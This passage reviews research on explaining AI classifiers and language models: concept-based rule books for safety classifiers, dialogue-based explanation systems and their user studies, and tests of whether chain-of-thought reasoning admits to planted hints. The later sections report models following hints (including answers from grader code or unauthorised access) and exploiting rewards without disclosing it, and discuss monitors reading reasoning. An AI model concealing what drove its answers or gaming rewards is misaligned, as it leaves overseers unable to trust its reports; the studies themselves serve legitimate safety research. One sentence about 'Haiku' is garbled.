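In the paper's main example, a classifier wrongly marks the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. CLoVE explains the decision in four steps.

1. A separate language model, the generator, argues that the question is harmful and condenses its argument into a few concepts. It then does the same for harmless.
2. LIME, the word-blanking method that ContextCite resembles, finds the words that pushed the classifier towards each answer. They are "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
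3. A language model acting as verifier discards every concept that these words do not support.
4. The remaining concepts for the classifier's actual answer go after "because", and those for the other answer go after "despite".

The result is "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry". The "despite" half can help a developer fix the classifier. For example, if the classifier marks a question about building a weapon in Minecraft as harmful despite the video-game context, the developer could rewrite its definition of harm to exclude fiction.

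However, the concepts come from the generator, not the classifier. Many safety classifiers can output only a label, without reasons. LIME's list of words is the only link between the concepts and the classifier, and the link is loose because "cut off" could support many concepts besides "distressing imagery". Gajcin and colleagues describe the verified concepts as causally sufficient to flip the decision, but CLoVE never rewrites a prompt without a concept to see whether the decision changes.

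The choice of LIME also matters, because a similar method might keep different concepts. Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, compared such methods on text classifiers and found that most agreed only loosely. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, give the model's decisions a larger role. They also use a language model to propose concepts, but then fit a readable regression that relates the concepts to a judge's choices.

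### From single reasons to a rule book

GloVE turns the local explanations into a graph. Each concept is a node, and an arrow runs from every "because" concept to every "despite" concept in the same explanation. The fish question adds four arrows, including one from "cutting off heads" to "culinary context". A graph of many decisions is too large to read, so GloVE shrinks it by repeating these steps:

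1. Pick a group of concepts that have similar meanings and support the same decision.
2. Ask a language model for several labels that might cover the group.
3. Choose the label that the most concepts imply, according to FactReasoner, a tool that estimates how likely one statement is to follow from another.
4. Merge the concepts that imply the label with a probability above a threshold t, and attach their arrows to the merged node.

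Suppose a group contains "cutting off heads", "stabbing" and "sharpening knives". The first two imply "violent acts" and the third does not, so GloVE merges the first two and leaves the third unchanged.

At the end, each node becomes a rule, such as "harmful if violent acts, despite culinary or fictional context". The rule applies when a text contains the main concept and at least one of the "despite" concepts. A node with no arrows becomes a plain "if" rule.

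Read literally, the example rule does not cover a violent request with no mitigating context, so that case would need its own rule. Rules can also conflict. If the classifier allowed other prompts because of their fictional context despite violent acts, a violent request set in fiction would satisfy two rules with opposite answers. Earlier methods such as *GLocalX* also build global explanations by merging local rules, and Bobek and Mozolewski warn that rules from different neighbourhoods of the data may conflict.

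Gajcin and colleagues prove that merging preserves the arrows, and give a lower bound on how probable each merged concept is, given the original ones. Each round multiplies the bound by t, so with t = 0.9, five rounds reduce it to about 0.59 of its original value. Both proofs connect the rule book to the local explanations, not to the classifier, so GloVE will include any wrong reasons the generator proposed in its summary.

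### How often the rules match the classifier

Fidelity is the share of the classifier's decisions that the rules reproduce. The baseline is GELPE, the method that Agiollo and colleagues introduced, which picks out locally important words and fits a decision tree to them. On seven sets of prompts, the fidelity scores were:

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
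|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE averages 0.85 and GELPE averages 0.52. For Llama Guard, GloVE averages 0.78 and GELPE averages 0.80, and GloVE scores higher only on SafeRLHF. Small gaps mean little, because GloVE's scores in a separate experiment in the same paper differ from these by up to 0.09.

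### The rule "always harmful"

If a classifier marks 95 of 100 prompts as harmful, the rule "always harmful" has a fidelity of 95%, even though it doesn't describe how the classifier tells harmful prompts from harmless ones. The rule's F1 is also high, at 0.97, because its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 1. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of the best constant rule.

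The paper's main results omit the share of prompts each classifier marked as harmful, but the datasets and scores give some indication. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests are collections of harmful requests, so a competent classifier should flag nearly all of them. On HarmBench, the rule "always harmful" would probably have come close to GloVE's 0.98. GELPE's 0.34 is therefore evidence that the baseline failed badly, but not that GloVE found the classifier's criteria. On AgentHarm with Llama Guard, GloVE had a fidelity of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.96, the same scores "always harmful" would get if the classifier flagged 93% of the prompts.

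The opposite constant rule, "never harmful", also does well in places. On OpenAI's moderation set with Llama Guard, GELPE had higher fidelity than GloVE but a much lower F1 (0.28 compared with 0.67), so most of its matches were on prompts that Llama Guard classified as harmless. When Gajcin and colleagues ran GloVE without FactReasoner on this set, fidelity rose from 0.56 to 0.73 but F1 fell from 0.60 to zero. An F1 of zero means that the rules never correctly predicted "harmful", so all their matches were on prompts classified as harmless. "Never harmful" would therefore have matched Llama Guard at least 73% of the time on that run, compared with 56% for GloVE's full rule book. The F1 scores from other runs imply a somewhat different balance of harmful and harmless prompts, so the 73% is only a rough guide.

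### Matching decisions without following the rules

Even when the rules beat every constant rule, the classifier may be using different criteria. Suppose it flags any prompt containing "cut off", while the rule book states "harmful if violent acts". The two agree on a collection of prompts if the violent ones are exactly those containing the phrase, but they disagree on a prompt asking how to cut off a loose thread. Only prompts unlike those in the collection can reveal the difference.

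The robustness tests give some evidence of this. Gajcin and colleagues altered 100 prompts from each of five datasets by surrounding them with unrelated text, expanding them, substituting synonyms or making simpler changes such as removing spaces. They then measured how far accuracy fell against the datasets' own labels. The rules' accuracy never fell by more than 0.10, while Granite Guardian's fell by 0.29 on OpenAI's moderation set when unrelated text surrounded the prompts.

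A faithful set of rules should make the same mistakes as the classifier, yet the paper counts the rules' stability as a strength. On those surrounded prompts, the rules' accuracy rose by 0.04 while the classifier's fell, so two accuracies that had been almost equal now differed by about 0.32. The rules must therefore have disagreed with the classifier on at least about 32% of those prompts. If the 100 prompts were typical of the dataset, fidelity fell from 0.83 to 0.68 at best.

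Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, ran a stricter test by first using system instructions to plant 14 rules in GPT and Llama models. The rules changed how a model explained topics with certain properties, along the lines of "if a topic is controversial, oversimplify it". Each model rated many topics on 11 properties, such as controversy and familiarity, and software measured the length, readability and tone of its explanations.

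RuleFit, a standard rule-extraction method, fits decision trees to such numbers, treats each path through a tree as a candidate rule, and uses a LASSO penalty to keep only a few. It ranked the planted rule first about 31% of the time. Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, steers the trees towards properties with high Shapley values and ranked the planted rule first 57% of the time. Accuracy fell when the planted rules combined several conditions, and Sovrano notes that even these rules were simpler than many real ones. The study did not test GloVE, but it shows that rule extraction can often produce plausible rules that are wrong.

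Gajcin and colleagues also tested whether people could use the rules. They gave 18 co-workers an explanation from either GloVE or GELPE and asked them to predict the classifier's decisions on ten prompts from XSTest, which tests for excessive caution. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, which is not a significant difference, but participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful (p = 0.04). No group worked without an explanation, so the study cannot show whether either method helped. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

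### Describing how two models differ

A developer choosing between two models may only need to know how their behaviour differs, not why. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) automates this comparison for writing style. GPT-4o reads batches of prompts with both models' answers and proposes scales on which the answers differ, such as formal to friendly. Two other language models then judge which answer in each new pair is higher on each scale. VibeCheck drops scales on which the judges rarely agree or the models barely differ, then looks for new ones in the pairs whose answers the remaining scales do not distinguish.

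The test uses answers held back from this process. A simple classifier predicts, from the judges' scores alone, which model wrote each answer and which answer the user preferred. For Llama-3-70B against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, it identified the model correctly about 80% of the time and the preferred answer 61% of the time. Llama's answers were friendlier and funnier, used more bold and italics, and commented less on ethics.

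A ready-made list of ten scales identified the model only 72% of the time but predicted preferences just as well, at 61%. VibeCheck's scales were therefore better at telling the models apart than at explaining why people prefer one. Dunlap and colleagues add that an answer may seem engaging because it is accurate, in which case engagement is not the reason the user preferred it. Repeated runs can also produce different scales. In a comparison of ChatGPT with human writers, VibeCheck found most of the differences that 200 annotators reported but missed ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts.

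*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) instead looks for words that one model predicts better than another. For each of about 80 million words of text, it combines a numerical representation of the word's context with the probability that each model gave the word. A sparse autoencoder finds groups of similar cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels the groups where the models clearly differ. Larger models were better at old spellings and dialect. The chat version of Llama-2-7B was worse than the base version at predicting text overall, but did better in 17 of the 26 groups that distinguished them.

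Claude rechecks each label against examples from the same group, which cannot show whether the label holds for new text. Tjuatja and Neubig therefore made eight predictions about what Llama-2-13B and OLMo-2-13B would write when generating freely, for instance that Llama would produce more tabs and OLMo more commas. In 500 texts from each model, six of the eight held. One of the other two concerned the word "morrow", which never appeared in that sample but later appeared 20 times in 5,000 texts from Llama and never in OLMo's.

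*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) has the most direct test of a description, though it compares pairs of small classifiers for tabular data, not language models. A language model reads a sample of inputs with both classifiers' outputs and describes how the classifiers differ. A second language model uses this description, new inputs and one classifier's outputs to predict the other classifier's outputs.

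VERBA reached up to 80% accuracy on pairs of classifiers that disagreed on 20–25% of inputs. But a predictor that ignored the description and copied the first classifier's outputs would score 75–80%, the same base-rate problem as with "always harmful". Doda and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting accuracy separately for agreements and disagreements. For logistic regressions predicting blood donation, descriptions by Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 83% accuracy where the classifiers agreed and 64% where they disagreed. Copying would have scored 100% and 0%, so the descriptions conveyed some information about the differences, though they also led to some false predictions of disagreement.

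The descriptions improved when the language model was also given the classifiers' internal structure, but only if that structure was already a set of rules. For decision trees on the same data, Gemini's accuracy rose from 70% to 75% on disagreements and from 83% to 94% on agreements. Giving the language models the weights of small neural networks typically added 3–5% at most.

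## Asking questions through a dialogue system: TalkToModel and its successors

A rule book like GloVE's cannot answer a question that its rules do not cover, such as how the classifier treats a particular group of cases. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system that people can question in ordinary English. A language model translates each question into a formal query, ordinary code runs the query on the model being explained, and a template turns the result into a sentence. TalkToModel explained classifiers that predicted diabetes, credit risk or reoffending from tabular data. Later systems applied the design to language models.

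### One question and one follow-up

Suppose a nurse asks how important body mass index (BMI) is for the diabetes classifier's predictions on patients over 30. The language model T5 translates the question into something like "filter age greater than 30 and important bmi". The query language has 24 operations, including selecting a group, changing a value, ranking features and finding counterfactuals. Slack and colleagues trained T5 on tens of thousands of pairs of questions and queries, which they generated from 687 templates. As T5 writes a query, the software blocks any token that would break the query language's grammar, so the query can always run.

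Ordinary code then selects the patients over 30 and calculates attribution scores for the classifier's predictions on them. In the published example, BMI had an average rank of 2.86 among eight features (1 is the most important). The code produces the whole reply without a language model by inserting this number into a prewritten sentence, which also repeats that the answer concerns patients over 30.

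The nurse now asks which two features matter more than BMI "for these people". T5 receives only the latest message, which does not identify the people, so it writes a query such as "previous filter and topk 2". The code finds the last filter used in the conversation, "age greater than 30", and applies it again. The reply lists glucose and a measure of family history as the two most important features. This answers the question only because BMI came third. If BMI had come first, the same query would have listed it too.

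The nurse does not have to choose an attribution method. TalkToModel runs Kernel SHAP and four versions of LIME, and keeps the one whose top-ranked features affect the prediction most. With f(x) as the classifier's prediction for a patient, it adds small random noise to the top k features many times and calculates

D(k) = average of |f(x) − f(x with noise in the top k features)|.

A method's score is D(1) + D(2) + … + D(K), where K is half the number of features. Suppose noise in glucose shifts the prediction by 0.04 and noise in age shifts it by 0.01. D(1) is then 0.04 for a method that ranks glucose first and 0.01 for one that ranks age first.

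### Extending the design to language models

InterroLang, by Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023), adapted TalkToModel to models that process text. It added new operations, including one that explains a prediction in free text. It used several separately trained language models to interpret questions and write explanations.

*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model to answer fact-checking or common-sense questions, translate the user's questions about those answers into queries, and explain its answers. If the user asks why the model gave its answer to example 26, the query is "filter id 26 and rationalize". Other queries run attribution tools such as integrated gradients, look up similar examples or produce a counterfactual.

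With "rationalize", the model writes a self-explanation, and no tool measures anything. The explanation appears in the same chat window as attribution scores calculated from the model's internals, so a user may trust both equally. Wang and colleagues regard self-explanation as crucial for faithfulness, but Haiku's claim to have carried the one shows that a model's explanation of itself can be wrong.

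### Three places where an error can enter

A reply from such a system can be wrong because the system misinterpreted the question, because the tool produced an unfaithful explanation, or because the reply includes something that was not in the tool's output.

Misreading a question is the easiest error to measure. Slack and colleagues tested T5 on questions that crowdworkers had reworded. The largest version produced exactly the right query for 63.5% of questions about credit, 66.4% about reoffending and 76.8% about diabetes. When the right query required a combination of operations that was not in the training examples, accuracy was only 24% to 51%. On 119 questions for LLMCheckup, accuracy ranged from 47% for the smallest model to 88% for the largest. The higher scores came from a two-step method in which the model first picks an operation and then fills in the details. All these models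 are old, and current ones would probably misread fewer questions.

When the system misreads a question, the error can be hard to notice. The grammar forces every query to be valid, so the user usually gets a correct answer to a different question. TalkToModel's reply templates help, since a nurse who asked about patients over 30 can see if the reply concerns patients under 30.

Nobody can give an error rate for the tools, because the true reasons behind the predictions are unknown. Slack and colleagues instead measured how far the diabetes predictions moved when they changed different features. With TalkToModel's choice of method, changing the features ranked as important moved the predictions by 0.107, and changing the unimportant ones moved them by 0.006. With SHAP alone, the figures were 0.083 and 0.031. TalkToModel chooses its method by a very similar test, so part of this advantage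 is built in. Choosing the best of five attribution methods also doesn't correct faults that all five share.

Some of LLMCheckup's tools rely on language-model output, including one that is supposed to reword an input without changing its meaning. With two 7-billion-parameter models, the answers to half of the common-sense questions changed after rewording. A user cannot tell from this whether the model is sensitive to wording or the tool changed the question's meaning.

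Templates cannot embellish a result, but a language model that writes the reply can. Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025), took 20 exchanges from real conversations about credit and diabetes predictions. They gave a GPT model the tool's output, told it to add nothing, and had it write a new reply to replace each template. Nine experts and 11 laypeople then rated both versions from 1 to 5. Their average ratings for factual correctness were:

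| Source of the explanation | Experts: template | Experts: GPT | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| All | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

The experts thought GPT had made the replies less accurate, except where it only had to rephrase a text. It did worst with SHAP scores. The prompt described a bar chart and explained what each direction meant, but GPT sometimes followed the usual convention instead and reversed the meaning of the bars. Laypeople's accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions. Both groups found GPT's replies much more useful, and laypeople preferred them even for SHAP scores.

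These are rough ratings rather than counts of errors. Even the three most consistent experts hardly agreed about factual correctness, and technical faults hid some of the SHAP charts from participants. The finding about SHAP is still credible because Feustel and colleagues identified the mistake behind it.

### What people gain from asking questions

TalkToModel outperformed a popular dashboard in its own user study. Slack and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare workers, most with no experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each participant answered five questions about the diabetes classifier using TalkToModel and five similar ones using the dashboard, in random order. The healthcare workers attempted 86% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 92% of those right, compared with 75% and 66% for the dashboard. The trained group correctly answered every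 question they attempted with TalkToModel and 62.5% of those they attempted with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

Participants answered questions such as whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49. These questions tested whether people could find what a tool had calculated, and typing a question is easier than searching through menus. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions that required several steps there. The study did not test whether participants could predict the classifier's behaviour or notice its errors, and Slack and colleagues warn that easier access could create a false sense of trust.

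People may also want to discuss an explanation they already have. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, built EMCEE, which answers questions about explanations of image classifiers. They had LLaVa-1.5, a model that processes images and text, write practice conversations, removed replies that a detector marked as false, and trained the model on the rest. They repeated this over several rounds. The detector classified 79.5% of test sentences correctly, so some false replies probably remained in the training data.

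Zhang and colleagues divided 60 participants equally among EMCEE, the original LLaVa-1.5 and reading material without a chatbot. Before and afterward, they measured participants' understanding of the explanations, trust in them, and ability to pick the best classifier using explanations alone. The EMCEE group did best. The comparison with LLaVa-1.5 matters most because both groups had a conversation. Three annotators also judged EMCEE's answers more accurate, which suggests that the quality of the answers made a difference, not just the chance to ask questions.

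A more demanding test found no benefit from dialogue. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict hourly bike rentals with help from a model. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made errors such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Everyone saw charts of how each feature affected the predictions. Half could also question an assistant based on a language model, while the other half had a fixed list of written questions and answers. After 16 practice cases with feedback, participants made new predictions without the assistant or the list.

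| Measure | Assistant | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% |
| Regions of large error identified | 34% | 31% |
| Average prediction error (rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 |

None of these differences was significant. Both groups beat the model's own average error of 120.6, but they may have used common sense about cycling or learned from the feedback. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a larger sample to change the result much, since the observed effect was small. However, with about 21 people per group, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. Participants also made little use of the help they had. The result is therefore weak evidence against dialogue in general, but it does show that a good set of written answers is a serious alternative.

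### Following bad advice after a good explanation

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how explanations affect decisions. Each of 306 participants judged ten loan applications, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also use a dashboard or one of three chatbots to explore the advice, all with the same five explanation tools.

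The most informative cases are those where the person and the AI disagreed at first. If the person was right, they should keep their answer, and if the AI was right, they should switch. The average results were:

| Group | Final accuracy | Kept own correct answer | Switched to correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 57% | 35% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 50% |
| Chatbot with fixed options | 67% | 23% | 60% |
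| Same chatbot, with reminders of the user's own reasons | 64% | 26% | 52% |
| Free conversation with a GPT-4 agent | 63% | 11% | 48% |

All four groups given explanations abandoned correct answers much more often than the group given none. They also tended to accept more good advice, so the two effects largely cancelled out and accuracy did not differ significantly. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 70%, higher than any group's average. The explanations in this experiment did harm by making people follow the AI without helping them recognise when it was wrong, rather than by making them follow it too often overall.

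Most of the increase in over-reliance came with the explanations themselves. The dashboard had already halved the share of correct answers that people kept. The chatbot with fixed options was not significantly worse than the dashboard, but the GPT-4 agent was. He and colleagues, who added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the experiment, suggest that the agent's fluent replies gave people an exaggerated sense of understanding. That is plausible, but tiredness may also have contributed, because the GPT-4 group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group.

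Conversation does not necessarily raise trust. He and colleagues write in their abstract that the chatbots brought better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but their tests found no significant improvement in either. The features the GPT-4 group named as most important matched the AI's SHAP ranking significantly less well than those the dashboard group named. The GPT-4 group also reported slightly less trust than the other groups with explanations, yet it abandoned correct answers most often. People's reported trust in an AI can therefore be a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

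### Correcting conclusions that an explanation does not support

The argument for dialogue is that people need different information, and no designer can anticipate all of it. The online study of Explanation Navigator supports this. In 77.5% of their messages, participants asked for information missing from the explanation on their screen. But an ordinary chatbot that fetched the missing information did not correct earlier misunderstandings. One person interviewed by Xuan and colleagues still treated the features in a counterfactual as the most important ones after reading an explanation that ranked features by importance.

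Explanation Navigator checks each question against a written description of what the current explanation can support. Suppose an applicant is looking at curves that show how changing each feature alone would affect their score. They ask which feature mattered most, expecting the one with the steepest curve. The system explains that the curves show the effects of possible changes, not how much each feature contributed to the current score. It then displays an explanation that ranks the contributions.

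Xuan and colleagues tested participants on new applicants after taking the chatbot away. Six of the ten questions had no answer in the explanation provided, and the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The share of these that participants got right was:

| Help during practice | Feature importance chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short written note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that only says what the explanation cannot show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
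| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Accuracy also rose on the questions that the explanation did answer, from 67.6% to 80.4% for the importance chart, so participants had become better at telling which questions it could answer, rather than just choosing "cannot tell" more often. The online study had no group with an ordinary chatbot, and the evidence that one would do worse comes from only nine interviews. Participants also did not have to decide whether to accept an AI's advice, so it is unknown whether this kind of correction would have helped He and colleagues' participants keep their correct answers.

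## Whether stated reasoning admits to a planted hint

Systems like TalkToModel use separate tools to examine a model, but many recent language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. People often assume that it records how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought, and estimated that 21.7% of them base a method or a safety argument on this assumption.

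Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 12 open-weight models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

### Counting the admissions

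The test has four steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep the questions where the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning for those answers mentions the hint.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions with four options each, with these invented results:

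| Effect of adding the hint | Questions | Reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stayed the same | 120 | 30 |
| Answer changed to the hinted option | 60 | 24 |
| Answer changed to another option | 20 | 2 |

The disclosure rate is 24/60, or 40%. The 120 unchanged answers don't count because the hint may have played no part in them, in which case it was correct to leave it out of the reasoning. In the 30 of these that do mention the hint, the model may only be rejecting the professor's suggestion. Including all 200 questions would give a rate of 28%, which would be a poor measure of how openly the model reports real influences.

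Some of the 60 answers would have changed anyway, because a model that samples its words at random can answer the same question differently on a second try. The 20 changes to other options help to estimate how many. Each question has two options that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one, so chance moved about 10 answers to each. If chance also moved 10 answers to the hinted option, the hint itself changed only 50. Assuming the reasoning for those 10 chance changes never mentioned the hint, the corrected rate is 24/50, or 48%. In general,

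corrected rate = rate / [1 − q / ((n − 2) p)],

where p is the share of answers that changed to the hinted option, q is the share that changed to another option, and n is the number of options.

The correction can be large. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) asked two small models each question 500 times with a hint and 500 times without. A hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer, log[p / (1 − p)], by an amount that on average hardly depended on how likely that answer was before, even when the hint came from the user's dog. Suppose a hint raises the log-odds by 1 for an answer with a probability of 0.2. The new probability is about 0.4. With one run of each prompt, the answer changes to the hinted option in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases. Two runs without a hint would produce the same change in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases, so half of the apparent successes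 would be due to chance.

### From 2023 to the latest rates

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the new question, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the hints favoured wrong answers, the models wrote detailed arguments for those answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

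Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two models trained to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint:

- an opinion from an expert or the user
- a claim that the model had given this answer before
- a visual pattern
- an answer in the question's metadata
- an answer in the code that grades the test
- an answer obtained through unauthorised access.

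When a planted hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions.

Further training that rewarded correct answers made models disclose hints more often at first, but the gains soon levelled off. In other experiments, models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, and their reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the study as showing that reading a chain of thought can reveal unwanted behaviour but cannot rule it out.

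Young's study used the same six categories with 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and found that it did in 69.7% of cases. A second method first searched for keywords such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of language models. The two methods gave quite different rates:

| Hint | Claude as judge | Keywords, then panel |
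|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap between the keyword search and the judge is largest for the professor hint. A text that mentions the professor's view and then argues for the answer on other grounds passes the keyword search, but a judge may decide that the argument doesn't depend on the hint. The disclosure rate therefore depends heavily on what the researcher counts as disclosure.

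Young's rates are also higher than the earlier ones for reasons other than progress. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its rate in the 2025 study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Model size was a weak predictor of how much a model disclosed.

Someone who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn of the hint. By a rough keyword count, acknowledgments of the hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the final answer about 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as models suppressing the admission, but a final answer is a short summary that omits most of the reasoning.

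The test stops working if a model ignores the hints, because no changed answers remain to count. A post on the forum LessWrong, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, quotes Anthropic as having this problem, because its best tests relied on misbehaviour that it no longer regularly saw in recent models, which left it without a reliable measure. The post partly disputes this, because Claude models still followed hints in its experiments, though less often when the hint was wrong.

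### Preferences that arrive through a tool

A model working as an agent may also pick up hints from emails, notes or files it opens. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The hints were about the user's preferences, such as political views, and appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. Some stated the preference directly, while others required the model to infer it from raw material such as a browsing history.

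To count as an admission, the reasoning had to state a decision to adapt the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 models stated such a decision more often when the preference was in the user's message than when a tool supplied it, and more often when it was explicit. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

A low disclosure rate is less worrying if the model rarely follows the hint. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated

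share followed silently = share followed × (1 − disclosure rate).

A model that follows half the hints and discloses 60% of those cases follows 20% of all hints without disclosing them. OLMo disclosed little when the preference came from a tool, but it also seldom followed such preferences. Still, every model followed a larger share of preferences without disclosure when they came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

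Instructing models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the gap in openness between message and tool for seven models and widened it for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because they became less open about preferences in the user's message. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

Gema and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning helps a monitor model detect this behaviour. One monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, read transcripts and rated how far each answer had been adapted to a preference. With the reasoning included, it ranked a transcript that followed a preference above one that did not about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Including the reasoning raised this figure by only one or two percentage points, and only when the preference was in the user's message. A weaker monitor,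 GPT-4o-mini, gained two to three points in every condition.

### Editing the reasoning

Planted hints test whether the reasoning leaves something out. Another approach tests whether the model uses what it wrote. Lanham and colleagues introduced four such tests in 2023:

- cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer
- insert a mistake into one step and let the model continue
- reword the first part without changing its meaning and let the model continue
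- replace the reasoning with dots.

If the model relies on its reasoning, rewording should leave the answer alone and the other three changes should often alter it.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the reasoning. If someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why √144 is 12, the model can still recall the answer. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write. Deleting words from a prompt has the same problem.

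How much a model relies on its written reasoning seems to depend on the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and finds that they carry through to the rest of the model's output more on hard tasks than on easy ones. A study described in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* similarly links heavier reliance to harder problems and to training for reasoning, but not to model size. This makes sense because a model can often answer an easy question without writing out any reasoning.

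Tutek and colleagues (2025) change the model instead of the text, by training it to forget the content of one reasoning step. They then ask the question again without any reasoning, and if the answer changes, they count the step as faithful. A step can fail this test if the model can reach the same answer in other ways, and it can pass even if the reasoning omits a more important cause.

### Leaving out a cause and giving a false one

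Suppose a model changes its answer to C after reading the professor's hint and writes, "Copper conducts heat well, so the pan warms quickly, so the answer is C." Both facts are true, and both may have influenced the answer. The only fault may be that the reasoning doesn't mention the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly classify reasoning as unfaithful when it is only incomplete. A network combines many influences in parallel, so any short verbal account must leave some out. They first repeated the usual test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the changed answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then examined these cases in three ways.

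First, other tests showed that some of the reasoning in silent cases mattered. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of silent cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. The forgetting test found a faithful step in at least half of the silent cases that could be tested on Llama-3.2-3B. Neither result shows that the reasoning gave the reader a fair account of why the answer changed.

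Second, they sampled 128 replies per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k replies would mention the hint. If c of n replies that follow the hint also mention it, this chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. With the professor hint and 16 replies, it reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. For hints in metadata or visual marks, more replies hardly helped.

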